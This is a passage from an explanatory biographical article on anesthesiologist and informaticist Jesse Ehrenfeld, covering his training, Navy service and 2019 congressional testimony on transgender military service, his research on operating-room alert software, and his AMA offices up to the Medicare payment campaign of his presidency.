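# The career of Jesse Ehrenfeld, anesthesiologist, informaticist and AMA president

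## Medical training, academic posts and Navy service

Jesse Ehrenfeld (born 1978) is an American anesthesiologist and clinical informaticist who was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' association in the United States, from June 2023 to June 2024. He has spent most of his career at academic hospitals in Boston, Nashville and Milwaukee, and was also a Navy medical officer for about ten years. In January 2026 he joined Aidoc, a company that sells AI software to hospitals, as chief medical officer.

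Anesthesiologists keep patients unconscious or free of pain, and physiologically stable, during surgery. They give the drugs, monitor heart rate, blood pressure and breathing throughout the operation, and correct them when they drift. They also work in obstetric suites, pain clinics and intensive care units, so they come into contact with most of a hospital's departments, as Lee, Hitt and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist*.

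Clinical informatics is the medical subspecialty concerned with designing, using and evaluating information systems in patient care. According to Lee and colleagues, information technology staff keep a hospital's computers running, while informaticists study how the information in them could make care safer or cheaper, including how doctors and nurses actually use the systems. Informatics and anesthesiology overlap in the operating room because few other kinds of care produce measurements as quickly as anesthesia does. An anesthesia information management system (AIMS) automatically records vital signs, ventilator settings and drugs during an operation. Researchers can later analyze those records, as Ehrenfeld has done in much of his own research.

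### Training and certification

Most of the dates for Ehrenfeld's education come from his own *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). He earned a bachelor's degree at Haverford College in Pennsylvania in 2000, with honors from the chemistry department, and an MD at the University of Chicago's Pritzker School of Medicine in 2004. He then did all of his hospital training at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston: an internship in medicine (2004–05), a summer of anesthesia research, a three-year residency in anesthesiology that ended in August 2008, and a two-year research fellowship in anesthesia informatics that ended in August 2010. During the fellowship he earned a master's degree in public health at Harvard (2009) and taught at Harvard Medical School.

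On his CV, Ehrenfeld lists himself as director of the hospital's anesthesia informatics fellowship from 2009 to 2010, when he was still a fellow in the same subject. This suggests that the field was small at the time.

Clinical informatics was also too new to have a board examination. In the United States, specialty boards certify physicians who pass their examinations. Ehrenfeld earned certification in anesthesiology in 2009, and in 2013 he was among the first physicians certified in clinical informatics. According to Lee and colleagues, the boards issued 1,983 certificates in the subject from 2013 through 2018, and only 71 of them, a little under 4 percent, went to anesthesiologists. Most of the anesthesiologists who held the certificate in 2016 had no formal training in informatics, so Ehrenfeld's two-year fellowship was somewhat unusual even among them.

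The Medical College of Wisconsin, his later employer, gives the same sequence of training in *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, FAMIA, FASA*, a biography from his AMA presidency. Its patient-facing profile, *Jesse Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, FAMIA, FASA*, lists both certifications without dates. These pages are fairly weak confirmation, since employers usually write such pages from what the employee supplies.

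### Vanderbilt, 2010–2019

Ehrenfeld moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 2010 as an assistant professor of anesthesiology and of biomedical informatics. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2017, and by then he also held appointments in surgery and health policy. In his last two years there, he held the Joseph A. Johnson, Jr., Distinguished Leadership Professorship.

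The post closest to his research was in the Vanderbilt Anesthesiology & Perioperative Informatics Research Division. ("Perioperative" means before, during and after an operation.) He directed the division from 2010 to 2015 and was its associate director until he left, and he ran its monthly informatics seminar and journal club for most of that time. From 2011 to 2014 he was also Vanderbilt's medical director for perioperative quality and chaired the committee on improving it, so he had some authority over how the operating rooms worked while he was studying their records.

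His other line of work at Vanderbilt was the health of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) patients. He had begun this work in Boston, where he sat on the quality committee of Fenway Community Health Center, a clinic known for LGBTQ care. Ehrenfeld's CV lists him as director of Vanderbilt's LGBTQ health program from 2012 to 2019. The program called him co-director in 2015, in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Program Co-Director Jesse Ehrenfeld asks Secretary of Defense position*, so he seems to have shared the job for at least part of that time. Much of the LGBTQ health work listed in his CV is teaching. He directed a medical school course on sex, sexuality and sexual health from 2012 and a graduate certificate in LGBTQ health from 2013. In 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health gave him the agency's first Sexual and Gender Minority Research Investigator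 Award.

### Wisconsin and the endowment

In May 2019 the Medical College of Wisconsin (2019), a private medical school in Milwaukee, announced that Ehrenfeld would become a senior associate dean and director of the Advancing a Healthier Wisconsin Endowment on September 1. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Advancing a Healthier Wisconsin Endowment* reports the same move and date. He also became a tenured professor of anesthesiology and saw patients at Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee.

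Running the endowment was more a philanthropic job than an academic one. When Blue Cross & Blue Shield United of Wisconsin converted from a nonprofit insurer to a for-profit company, the proceeds went to the state's two medical schools. The Medical College of Wisconsin put its share into the endowment, a permanent fund valued at $560 million in the college's biography of Ehrenfeld. The college uses it to make grants for community health projects as well as biomedical research and education.

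The fund solicits applications through open calls. A 2020 call, carried by Urban Milwaukee, offered up to $6 million for work on health and health equity across the state. A nine-member board oversees the community side. In August 2025, the Medical College of Wisconsin (2025) appointed the interim head of Jewish Family Services, a social service agency, to the board. Later that year, the fund awarded nearly $10.9 million to 44 projects, an average of about $250,000 each. Ehrenfeld, then still executive director, argued in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Advancing a Healthier Wisconsin Endowment Awards Nearly $10.9 Million* that being inside a medical school lets the fund support community work and laboratory science together.

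Sources disagree about which post Ehrenfeld now holds in Wisconsin. When Aidoc hired him in January 2026, Stempniak reported in *Radiology vendor Aidoc hires former AMA president as chief medical officer*, citing LinkedIn, that Ehrenfeld was continuing as a part-time professor. The Medical College of Wisconsin's anesthesiology faculty page lists him as "Professor; Senior Associate Dean", and the American Medical Informatics Association's *Public Biography* describes him as running the endowment. Neither page is dated.

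Both pages are probably out of date. On April 1, 2026, the Medical College of Wisconsin (2026) advertised for the endowment's "next Executive Director", who would also be an associate provost. The college was therefore replacing Ehrenfeld as director, and the job no longer came with the title of senior associate dean, as it had in 2019. The best current description of his position there is part-time professor, though this relies on a secondhand report of a LinkedIn entry. His adjunct appointments are at Vanderbilt and the Uniformed Services University, the military's medical school in Maryland, not at the Wisconsin college.

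### Navy service

Ehrenfeld joined the Naval Reserve as a lieutenant in the Medical Corps in April 2008, a few months before he finished his residency. Reserve officers normally serve part time alongside a civilian job. He worked in the reserve units that supply medical staff to the Navy, and from 2012 to 2014 he was second in charge of a detachment of the unit at Camp Lejeune, the Marine Corps base in North Carolina.

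The Navy called Ehrenfeld to active duty in 2014, and he served at the NATO Role III Multinational Medical Unit in Kandahar, Afghanistan, from that September until April 2015. "Role III" is NATO's grade for a hospital inside the war zone that can provide specialist surgery and intensive care. His CV lists him as the unit's chair of anesthesiology, public affairs officer and coordinator of continuing medical education. His biographies name two operations for this single deployment because Operation Enduring Freedom, the American combat mission, ended during his tour and NATO's Resolute Support training mission began.

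After coming home, he co-directed a task force on personalized and digital medicine for the Navy Surgeon General from 2015 to 2017. Ehrenfeld's CV and the Wisconsin biography both identify it as a Navy task force, but Stempniak, working from Aidoc's announcement, places it in the office of the U.S. surgeon general, who is a different official.

The sources conflict more substantially on when he left. In his CV, Ehrenfeld dates his service from 2008 to 2018 and gives his final rank as commander. But the Associated Press (2019) called him "a Navy Reserve commander" in February 2019, just before he testified to a House subcommittee, and VUMC (2019) described him in similar terms a week after the hearing.

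The hearing points to 2018 as the end of Ehrenfeld's Navy service. In his written testimony, *Transgender Service in the Military Policy*, Ehrenfeld (2019) called himself a combat veteran and listed his positions in some detail, including an adjunct professorship, but claimed no current rank. The House Armed Services Committee's official record, *Transgender Service in the Military Policy* (2020), gives rank and branch for the five serving members who testified beside him, but only "Dr." for Ehrenfeld. The chairwoman also introduced him as a veteran. A news agency or a university press office could easily have carried over an old title. He may also have stopped active reserve work before his commission formally ended, in which case both versions would be partly right. Without a Navy separation record, 2018 is the better date.

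### The Carter exchange and the 2019 testimony

Ehrenfeld's best-known moment in uniform came on February 22, 2015, when Ashton Carter, in his first week as defense secretary, took questions from troops in Kandahar. Ehrenfeld, by then a lieutenant commander, asked what Carter thought of transgender service members serving in an austere environment like Kandahar. Military rules still barred transgender Americans from serving openly at the time.

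According to the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary Carter at a Troop Event in Kandahar, Afghanistan*, Carter first said he had not studied the matter much since taking office. He started from the principle that the military should make service attractive to the best people in the country. He was "very open-minded" about their personal lives, provided they could do what the military needed of them, and concluded, "I don't think anything but their suitability for service should preclude them."

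Carter promised nothing, and the phrase "suitability for service" left the main dispute open, because the existing rules deemed transgender people medically unsuitable. But The Advocate (2015), an LGBTQ news magazine, reported that these were Carter's first on-record comments on the ban and the most encouraging yet from any Pentagon official. NBC News' *Defense Secretary Carter* opened with his remark that gender identity alone should not bar anyone from serving.

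The Pentagon lifted the ban sixteen months later, on June 30, 2016. The Associated Press has said Ehrenfeld "helped push" for the change, but how much the question contributed is unclear. It led Carter, then a new secretary, to take a public position before he had a policy, which probably helped the people already working on one. Nothing in the transcript suggests that he changed his mind on the spot.

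President Donald Trump's first administration moved to restore restrictions on transgender military service, and in January 2019 the Supreme Court allowed it to begin enforcing them, with some exceptions, while lawsuits continued. On February 27, 2019, Ehrenfeld, the only physician on the panel, testified at a House hearing alongside five serving troops. According to Good Morning America (2019), the five were the first active-duty transgender troops to testify before Congress. Ehrenfeld was chair-elect of the AMA's Board of Trustees but testified in a personal capacity, and pointed out that the AMA shared his view.

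Ehrenfeld's central claim was that there is "no medically valid reason" to exclude transgender people from the military, including those diagnosed with gender dysphoria, the distress a person can feel when gender identity and assigned gender do not match. The Defense Department had justified its policy partly by citing "considerable scientific uncertainty" about whether treatment works. Ehrenfeld answered with a report by retired military surgeons general, who found the treatment effective and accused the department of reading the research selectively. He also cited the department's own figures, which showed that 40 percent of service members with the diagnosis had deployed to the Middle East and that only one of them had failed to complete the deployment for mental health reasons. Transition-related care had cost $2.2 million in fiscal year 2017, less than 0.1 percent of the health budget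 for active-duty forces.

Ehrenfeld also argued from experience that a ban damages readiness by making patients lie to their physicians. He had joined the Navy under "Don't ask, don't tell", the rule that required gay service members to conceal their sexuality, and he told the subcommittee that he had hidden his own from his shipmates. As a military doctor, he had then treated transgender patients who were afraid to tell him things that affected their fitness to fight.

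The deployment and cost figures seem to be the strongest part of the testimony because they came from the department whose policy he was attacking. The report by the retired surgeons general is somewhat weaker as independent evidence because its publisher, the Palm Center research institute, had long argued for open service. The personal observations cannot show how common the problem was.

Trent Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Republican, did not dispute that the serving witnesses were good soldiers and sailors. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record, he argued that the military screens every recruit for medical and behavioral health, and that the administration's policy appeared to replace categories with individual assessment under the same standards for everyone. Ehrenfeld said the policy did the opposite by excluding a class of people who could meet those standards.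 Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether gender dysphoria should disqualify someone in itself, or only when it leaves that person unable to serve.

The restrictions took effect in April 2019, and President Joe Biden revoked them in January 2021. In January 2025 Trump signed a new order against transgender service, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it with a policy that presumptively disqualifies people with gender dysphoria. Sanders (2026), in *Transgender Troops Handed Major Win in Fight Against Trump's Military Ban*, describes the policy as far broader than earlier rules because it applies to serving troops as well as recruits. Judge Ana Reyes blocked the policy in March 2025, but the Supreme Court, in a separate case, later let the Pentagon enforce it while litigation continued.

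On June 1, 2026, a divided federal appeals court ruled that the military could not expel the serving transgender troops who had sued, but could keep turning away transgender recruits (ABC News, *Appeals court blocks removal of transgender troops, but allows restrictions on recruits*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that courts have no power to second-guess such military decisions. On November 17, the court refused to suspend its ruling while the administration appeals to the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the order protects 27 people (ABC News, *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops*, 2026).

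Reyes certified the case as a class action on December 3, 2026. In *Federal Court Certifies Class of Transgender Servicemembers Challenging the Trump-Hegseth Military Ban*, Wolfson (2026), writing for one of the groups that represent the plaintiffs, expects the challenge to affect thousands of troops. Certification alone does not protect them from discharge, but a final judgment would apply to the whole class, including applicants and people who left under pressure. Sanders gives the trial dates as January 4 to 15.

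## Research on information systems in the operating room

Much of the research Ehrenfeld did in Boston and Nashville tests whether the software that keeps the anesthesia record can also warn clinicians while there is still time to act. Anesthesiologists used to write the record by hand, noting blood pressure and heart rate every few minutes while they looked after the patient. An anesthesia information management system (AIMS) records these readings automatically, and clinicians add events that monitors can't detect, such as the start of surgery. According to Lee and colleagues, some systems cover only the operation, while others also include the assessment before it and the notes made afterwards.

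The first anesthesia information management systems (AIMS) date from the 1980s and 1990s, and hospital-wide electronic records began to absorb them in the 2010s (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*). The anesthesia education publisher NYSORA reports that about 44 percent of academic medical centers had an AIMS or were installing one by 2007. A 2014 survey put the figure for American centers at 84 percent by the end of 2014. This survey is probably the 2014 paper on the spread of AIMS through academic departments that Ehrenfeld lists on his CV. His first papers on alerts came out in 2008 and 2009, when perhaps half of these centers still kept their anesthesia records on paper.

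### How an alert reaches a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data to give clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations. In a typical early system, the monitor takes a reading and the anesthesia information management system (AIMS) writes it to a database. A second program checks the database at fixed intervals against a rule, such as "ten minutes without a blood pressure". If the data match the rule, it sends a message to the clinician's pager or the computer screen beside the patient.

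Some early uses were clerical. Ehrenfeld co-wrote a 2008 paper on software that checked anesthesia records for documentation errors and sent text messages to the clinicians. Documentation improved within five days. It also improved on weekends, when the software sent no messages, so clinicians seem to have learned from the weekday reminders.

Delay does little harm when a message concerns a missing form, but it may make a message about a patient useless. In *Implications of event entry latency on anesthesia information management decision support systems*, Epstein, Dexter and colleagues (2009) measured the delay in about 48,000 operations at one hospital. Ehrenfeld was the third of the four authors. They calculated how soon after the beginning and end of surgery a database search could have found each event.

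The network added less than a second and the AIMS about 30 seconds. Most of the remaining delay came from the interval between searches. If events happen at random times, the average wait is half the interval, or five minutes for a program that searches every ten. The measured averages were close to half the interval. But the slowest 5 percent of events took longer than a full interval, which the search schedule cannot explain. Clinicians had rarely edited the times afterwards (0.7 percent of cases for each event), so late entry is the more likely cause. At a second hospital with a different AIMS, the typical delay was only a few minutes longer, but delays for the slowest tenth of events were much longer, at 8 to 30 minutes depending on the search interval.

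An electronic whiteboard using such data could show an operation as still under way well after it had ended. Epstein and colleagues advised hospitals to check their own delays before relying on alerts, though they did not measure whether delays harmed patients or disrupted schedules.

### Gaps in the blood pressure record

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' monitoring standard calls for a blood pressure reading at least every five minutes. Readings sometimes stop because someone disconnects the monitor to turn the patient, or because nobody restarts the cuff. *No BP During NIBP*, a case report on the federal patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a nurse anesthetist who left the cuff off for more than an hour during a heart procedure. The nurse kept writing the same reading in the paper record, so it showed no gap.

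In *Automatic notifications mediated by anesthesia information management systems reduce the frequency* (2011), Ehrenfeld, Epstein and colleagues examined 212,706 electronic records from three large academic hospitals. They counted operations with at least one gap of ten minutes or more between readings, then installed alerts at two of the hospitals and left the third unchanged. A $50,000 research fellowship grant listed in Ehrenfeld's CV appears to have paid for part of the work.

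| Hospital | Alert | Operations with a gap, before | Operations with a gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | After 10 minutes | 1.48% | 0.79% |
| B | After 10 minutes | 2.72% | 2.45% (not significant) |
| B | After 6 minutes | 2.72% | 1.54% |
| C | None | 7.03% | 7.13% (not significant) |

An alert that fires after a ten-minute gap in readings cannot prevent that gap, so if the alert caused the improvement at Hospital A, it must have changed how clinicians behaved afterwards. At Hospital B, the rate fell significantly only when the alert came at six minutes, which left four minutes to take a reading. Newswise's *Anesthesia Information Management System Alerts Can Improve Patient Care*, a summary of a later review by Epstein and colleagues, reports that the number of weekly alerts stayed about the same over four years of follow-up. Clinicians apparently responded to the alerts but continued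 to need them, so the hospital had to keep the system running.

The study was a nonrandomized before-and-after comparison. The steady rate at Hospital C makes a general trend a less likely explanation, but Hospital C started with far more gaps than the other two hospitals, so it is a rough comparison at best.

It is also somewhat unclear what a gap in the record means. The researchers found no gaps in a sample of 500 paper records from a week when Hospital A's electronic system was down. Clinicians may have been more careful that week, but they may also have filled in readings they never took. *Mean arterial pressures bracketing prolonged monitoring interruptions have negligible systematic differences* (2011), published in the same journal issue, notes that clinicians interpolate values when they chart vital signs across a gap. Tewfik and colleagues describe the same habit on a larger scale.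 Anesthesiologists once took pride in "train tracks", paper records with smooth readings that were, at worst, made up. An electronic record with more gaps may therefore be more accurate.

The 2011 study did not measure whether patients did better, and the evidence that gaps in blood pressure readings harm them is indirect. The companion paper found that blood pressures on either side of a gap hardly differed from those in matched operations without one. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a larger analysis of 139,509 adults, in which long intervals between readings were associated with a higher risk of low blood pressure, though the researchers stressed that the intervals were not the cause.

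These findings are compatible, since a gap can delay the discovery of low blood pressure but does not cause it. MPOG, a consortium of hospitals that pools anesthesia records, now treats avoiding gaps longer than ten minutes as a measure of quality. This seems reasonable as a safety standard, although none of these studies showed that closing the gaps prevented an injury.

### Low oxygen and high glucose

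Electronic records also let researchers count events that clinicians might not report. In 2010 Ehrenfeld and five colleagues published a study of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, during surgery, based on 95,407 anesthesia records from two institutions. According to the summary in *The oxygen reserve index (ORI)*, oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent in 6.8 percent of patients, and 3.5 percent, or roughly 3,300 people, had a severe episode, below 85 percent for two minutes or longer. The study had no alert or comparison group, so it doesn't show how much harm the hypoxemia did or whether software could prevent it.

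The glucose reminder at Vanderbilt is the best evidence that Ehrenfeld's own software helped patients. High blood glucose around the time of surgery is associated with more infections. Zapf, Henson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perioperative Glucose Pragmatic (PROGRAM) Trial* that a busy anesthesiologist can overlook it because it has few immediate effects during the operation. The Vanderbilt system identified patients with diabetes, detected whether they had received insulin, checked for a recent glucose measurement and reminded the clinician if there was none. It recommended measuring glucose every hour for patients given insulin during surgery and every two hours for other patients with diabetes.

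In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Alerts ease surgery for patients with diabetes* (2012), Ehrenfeld said the reminder's results were "likely to change care for the thousands of patients with diabetes" who have surgery every day. Five years later, he and four colleagues published a full evaluation covering 3,994 operations before the reminder was introduced and 11,901 after.

Clinicians measured glucose in 61.6 percent of operations before the change and 87.3 percent afterwards. The share of patients who reached the recovery room with glucose above 250 mg/dl fell from 11.0 to 7.2 percent, and dangerously low readings did not rise significantly. Surgical infections fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, or about one fewer for every 200 patients. The abstract reports this as a 55.4 percent relative reduction, but a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 is a reduction of about a third. The larger figure may express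 the drop as a percentage of the later rate, since the earlier rate was roughly 55 percent higher.

The researchers tested whether the infection rate shifted when the reminder began, beyond any existing trend, and also compared 7,604 patients matched on recorded characteristics. The fall in infections remained statistically significant in both analyses. Neither analysis can rule out some other change at the hospital around the same time, such as better infection control, and the researchers acknowledged that the design was only quasi-experimental. The increase in glucose checks deserves more confidence than the fall in infections because it is much larger and the software directly prompted clinicians to make those checks.

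### A negative result in the recovery unit

After surgery, patients go to a recovery unit. If the unit is full, they wait in the operating room and delay the next case. In *Lack of utility of a decision support system to mitigate delays*, Ehrenfeld, Dexter and colleagues (2013) tested whether warning the nurse in charge that the unit was filling up would reduce these delays. Before building such a system, they used three years of records to reconstruct the number of patients in one hospital's unit, minute by minute, and simulated the alerts.

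The researchers deliberately favored the system by assuming that some patient was always ready to leave and that a hospital bed was always free. Even so, at most 23 percent of the alerts came 30 to 60 minutes before the unit exceeded its limit. Fewer than half were useful even when the researchers counted alerts that came 15 to 90 minutes ahead. They also considered using alerts to give the last free place to whichever operating room needed it more, but at most 45 percent of the alerts would have allowed that. An earlier meta-analysis had suggested that at least 70 percent of automated messages should be useful.

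The researchers recommended against developing the system further and advised hospitals to match recovery staffing to past workload instead. The result is fairly convincing for that hospital because they had made every assumption in the system's favor. It also suggests that alerts in general are less useful when the recipient can't act on them quickly. An anesthesiologist can restart a blood pressure cuff in seconds, but a nurse who learns that the recovery unit is nearly full often can't free a bed in time.

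### Routine records in the SMART trial

The strongest patient-outcome study among these papers is *Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Critically Ill Adults* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2018), which tested a treatment and used information systems to run the trial. Ehrenfeld was the fourth of 18 named authors. The trial, known as SMART, compared ordinary saline with "balanced" intravenous fluids, whose salt content is closer to that of blood plasma. It enrolled 15,802 adults in five intensive care units at Vanderbilt between June 2015 and April 2017.

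The researchers randomized units, not individual patients. Each unit used one fluid for a month and then switched to the other. When a doctor ordered fluid, the electronic ordering system showed information about the trial and prompted the doctor to enter any reasons to avoid the assigned fluid. If there were none, it guided the doctor to order that fluid. Staff could still get the other fluid when a patient needed it.

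The hospital's ordinary records supplied diagnoses, laboratory results, fluid orders and deaths. Trial staff read charts by hand to confirm who had needed dialysis or similar treatment, without knowing which fluid each patient had received. The researchers had planned for 8,000 patients, assuming that 22 percent of those given saline would die or suffer serious kidney problems. When records from the previous year suggested about 15 percent, they extended the trial to keep enough statistical power.

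Within 30 days, 14.3 percent of patients given balanced fluids had died, started dialysis or suffered lasting kidney damage, compared with 15.4 percent of those given saline, or about one fewer for every 94 patients. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04, against a threshold of 0.048), and the difference in deaths alone (10.3 against 11.1 percent) was not significant. Clinicians knew which fluid they were giving.

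The researchers randomized the fluid and used the same software in both groups, so the result is evidence about the fluids and does not show that electronic ordering improves care. The study also showed that a hospital can run a very large randomized trial through its everyday records. Ehrenfeld was one of many people responsible for the study.

### Case duration and automatic documentation

In 2019 Ehrenfeld co-authored a pilot study that used machine learning to predict how long operations would last, which hospitals need to know when they schedule operating rooms. His CV also lists a 2013 paper on why the average time remaining is nearly constant once an operation has overrun its estimate. Better predictions could reduce overtime and idle rooms, but they would not by themselves make surgery safer.

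The U.S. Army has funded Ehrenfeld's work on automatic clinical documentation, in which software writes the record of care so that clinicians do not have to. An earlier Army-linked grant provided $15,000 in 2010 for a prototype "virtual monitoring station". Other researchers have since used radio tags to detect where an anesthesiologist is standing and which way they are facing. Tewfik and colleagues expect that records may eventually include such data.

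### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Blood pressure alerts still work roughly as the 2011 study suggested. Ikeda and Tsubokawa (2026), in *Automated alerts and intraoperative noninvasive blood pressure monitoring gaps*, studied 34,233 operations at a Tokyo hospital before and after it introduced a silent pop-up that appears after five minutes without a reading. The share of operations with a gap of ten minutes or more fell from 6.68 to 4.60 percent. After adjustment for patient mix and changes over time, the odds of such a gap were about a third lower.

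Ikeda and Tsubokawa also found that gaps were more common when the previous patient in the same room had an arterial line, a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously. Staff may slow or pause the cuff for a patient with an arterial line, and the monitor can carry that setting over to the next patient. No alert addresses this possible cause, but an automatic reset between operations might prevent some gaps. Like the 2011 paper, this study did not measure complications or deaths.

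In a more demanding test of Vanderbilt's glucose reminder, Zapf and colleagues added advice on insulin doses and compared the new version with the old one, alternating between them in blocks of about 12 weeks from October 2022 to October 2023. The trial was controlled but not randomized, because the order of the blocks was fixed. Among 4,558 operations on patients at high risk, 35 percent of those with the dosing advice and 37 percent of those with the plain reminder ended with high glucose, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians gave insulin about equally often in both groups, which suggests that not knowing the right dose was not the main obstacle.

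The trial had no group without a reminder, so it does not overturn the 2017 result. Zapf and colleagues also report that glucose checks fell when Vanderbilt temporarily lost the original reminder during a change of record systems, and recovered when the reminder returned. That is good evidence that the reminder changes what clinicians do.

Zapf and colleagues recorded 30 surgical infections with the dosing advice and 16 with the plain reminder, even though the reminder group was larger. They attribute the excess mainly to one surgical service, which later corrected the problem, rather than to the software. This explanation is plausible, but if infection rates at Vanderbilt can change that much for reasons unrelated to the software, such reasons could also have contributed to the fall that Ehrenfeld's group reported in 2017.

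Other hospitals have had better results with more detailed guidance. In January 2026, the University of Nebraska Medical Center reported another before-and-after study, covering more than 1,200 adults with diabetes. After the center built a glucose protocol into its electronic record, glucose control during surgery improved and complications did not increase.

There is little randomized evidence on the AIMS itself, and most of it concerns clerical work. Prpic, Lulic and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Efficiency of an Anesthesia Information Management System*, asked 24 anesthesiologists in Zagreb to enter data from an invented two-hour operation on paper and in an AIMS, in random order. The median time was 9 minutes in the AIMS and 19 on paper. The exact time saved is uncertain because the paper reports that the middle half of times ranged from 8 to 10 minutes for both methods, which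 is impossible with a median of 19. In a separate survey of 27 anesthesiologists, 70 percent often or always used the automatic drug-dose calculations built into the normal workflow, while 37 percent never used a ventilation calculator that they had to open separately.

Reminders can still produce large changes in specific tasks. Tewfik and colleagues cite a study in which better tracking and alerts raised correct repeat dosing of antibiotics from 4.3 to 73 percent. They also warn that clinicians override alerts when too many are poor, and that each override leaves a record that a lawyer can use in a malpractice case.

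Predicting problems has been harder. As a research fellow in 2008–10, Ehrenfeld worked on a project to replace reactive alerts with machine-learning predictions. Researchers have since built models that predict hypoxemia, but five of the eight covered in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a September 2026 review, come from a single hospital. To work during an operation, such models need a continuous connection between the patient's monitors and the electronic record, which most institutions still lack.

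## AMA offices and the presidency of 2023–24

Ehrenfeld worked his way up through the AMA for more than twenty years before he became its president. The presidency is highly visible but has little formal power, because other parts of the association set policy and run daily work.

### How the AMA works

The House of Delegates sets the AMA's policy and elects most of its officers. Under the AMA's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2025), state medical associations and national specialty societies send delegates to the House, roughly one for every 1,000 AMA members they represent. The two groups hold equal numbers of seats.

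The 21-member Board of Trustees governs the association between meetings of the House. It controls the money and carries out House policy. When the House has no policy on a subject, the Board works out a position from related past decisions. In urgent situations it can depart from existing policy by a two-thirds vote, but must then put its action before the House, according to the rules reproduced in *Further Enabling AMA BOT Expediency for Actions, Advocacy, and Responses* (2026), a resolution from seven medical societies.

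The Board also chooses the executive vice president, who is the AMA's chief executive and manages its staff and lobbying. James Madara held that job during Ehrenfeld's presidency, and John Whyte holds it now.

The president serves for one year as the "principal spokesperson" for the AMA's official policies. Presidents sit on the Board and can speak but not vote in the House of Delegates. The chair of the Board presides over its meetings and assigns work to the trustees, so Ehrenfeld probably had more say over the AMA's decisions as chair in 2019–20 than as president. One year is also short compared with the time Congress takes to pass a health bill. A president therefore deserves only part of the credit or blame for the AMA's results that year.

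### From student delegate to president

Most of the dates below come from Ehrenfeld's CV. The AMA's "sections" are groups for members such as students, residents and young physicians.

| Years | Organization | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–04 | AMA | Delegate, Medical Student Section |
| 2002–03, 2005–07 | AMA | Alternate delegate, House of Delegates |
| 2003–04, 2007–14 | AMA | Delegate, House of Delegates |
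| 2004–08 | AMA | Delegate, Resident and Fellow Section (governing council, 2008–09) |
| 2009–14 | AMA | Delegate, Young Physicians Section (governing council from 2011) |
| 2009–12 | Massachusetts Medical Society | Vice speaker |
| 2012–15 | Massachusetts Medical Society | Speaker |
| 2014 | AMA | Elected to the Board of Trustees |
| 2017–18 | AMA | Secretary of the Board |
| 2018–19 | AMA | Chair-elect of the Board |
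| 2019–20 | AMA | Chair of the Board |
| 2020–21 | AMA | Immediate past chair of the Board |
| 2022–23 | AMA | President-elect |
| 2023–24 | AMA | President |

The AMA confirms that Ehrenfeld was speaker of the Massachusetts Medical Society and calls him the youngest officer in the society's history, but his CV is the only source for the dates of his two speakerships there. Those dates overlap with his move to Nashville in 2010, so he held both posts largely while working in another state. He was also in Afghanistan for much of his first year as an AMA trustee.

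As a resident in Boston, Ehrenfeld helped write and pass the resolution that created the Massachusetts society's committee on LGBTQ issues. He later recalled a colleague warning him that continuing this work would end his career in organized medicine. But according to his CV, he became the committee's chair in 2008 and the society's vice speaker a year later.

The AMA's House of Delegates elected Ehrenfeld president-elect in June 2022. Under the AMA's rules, the president-elect automatically becomes president. He took office as the 178th president on June 13, 2023, and his term ended on June 11, 2024.

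### The claimed firsts

Fierce Healthcare's *From AI oversight to noncompete contracts, these issues were top of mind* and the Windy City Times, a Chicago LGBTQ newspaper, reported that Ehrenfeld was the first openly gay person to lead the AMA. The word "openly" is necessary because nobody can know whether any earlier president was gay.

AMIA, the informatics association, calls Ehrenfeld the first board-certified clinical informatician to lead the AMA. This is probably right, but the certificate has existed only since 2013, so few earlier presidents could have held it.

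The claim that he was the first anesthesiologist in the post is less well supported. It appears in *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, FASA, FAMIA, FCPP BIO*, a biography on a state anesthesiology society's website. In its 2022 election announcement, the AMA gave his specialty and noted that he was the first openly gay president-elect, but did not call him the first anesthesiologist in the role. The claim remains unconfirmed without a check of his predecessors' specialties.

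### The inaugural address

Ehrenfeld's first speech as president, *President Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, inauguration address, 2023 Annual Meeting* (2023), was mainly about unequal treatment in medicine. He began with the federal rules that had stopped him, as a gay man, from giving blood when a family member needed a transfusion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently relaxed the rules, and he gave much of the credit to a decade of advocacy by the AMA and others.

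He also said that Black women in the United States are at least three times as likely as white women to die during pregnancy, and that in Milwaukee 18 of every 1,000 Black infants die, compared with 3 of every 1,000 white infants.

Ehrenfeld also described his first House of Delegates meeting, in 2001, when he was a medical student. He admired the open debate but heard arguments against including gay people that made him doubt he would ever have a place in the AMA. He presented his election as proof that the association could change.

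The rest of the speech set out the AMA's existing priorities: Medicare payment, insurers' approval rules, burnout and political interference in care. It contained few specific proposals. Ehrenfeld made more in his later speeches.

### Medicare payment

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, pays physicians a set fee for each service. Unlike Medicare's payments to hospitals, these fees do not rise automatically with costs. In June 2023, the House of Delegates called for a national advocacy campaign to change this, and Ehrenfeld became its main public spokesman.

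The main figure he cited was a 26 percent fall, after inflation, in Medicare's payment rate for physicians since 2001. The rate had been cut by 2 percent in 2023 and was due to fall another 3.37 percent in January 2024, according to AMA material from November 2023. In *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, address at the 2023 Interim Meeting* (2023), he had the delegates email Congress from their phones. The AMA wanted Congress to stop the January cut and pass H.R. 2474, a bipartisan bill that would raise fees each year in line with the Medicare Economic Index, which measures the cost of running a practice.

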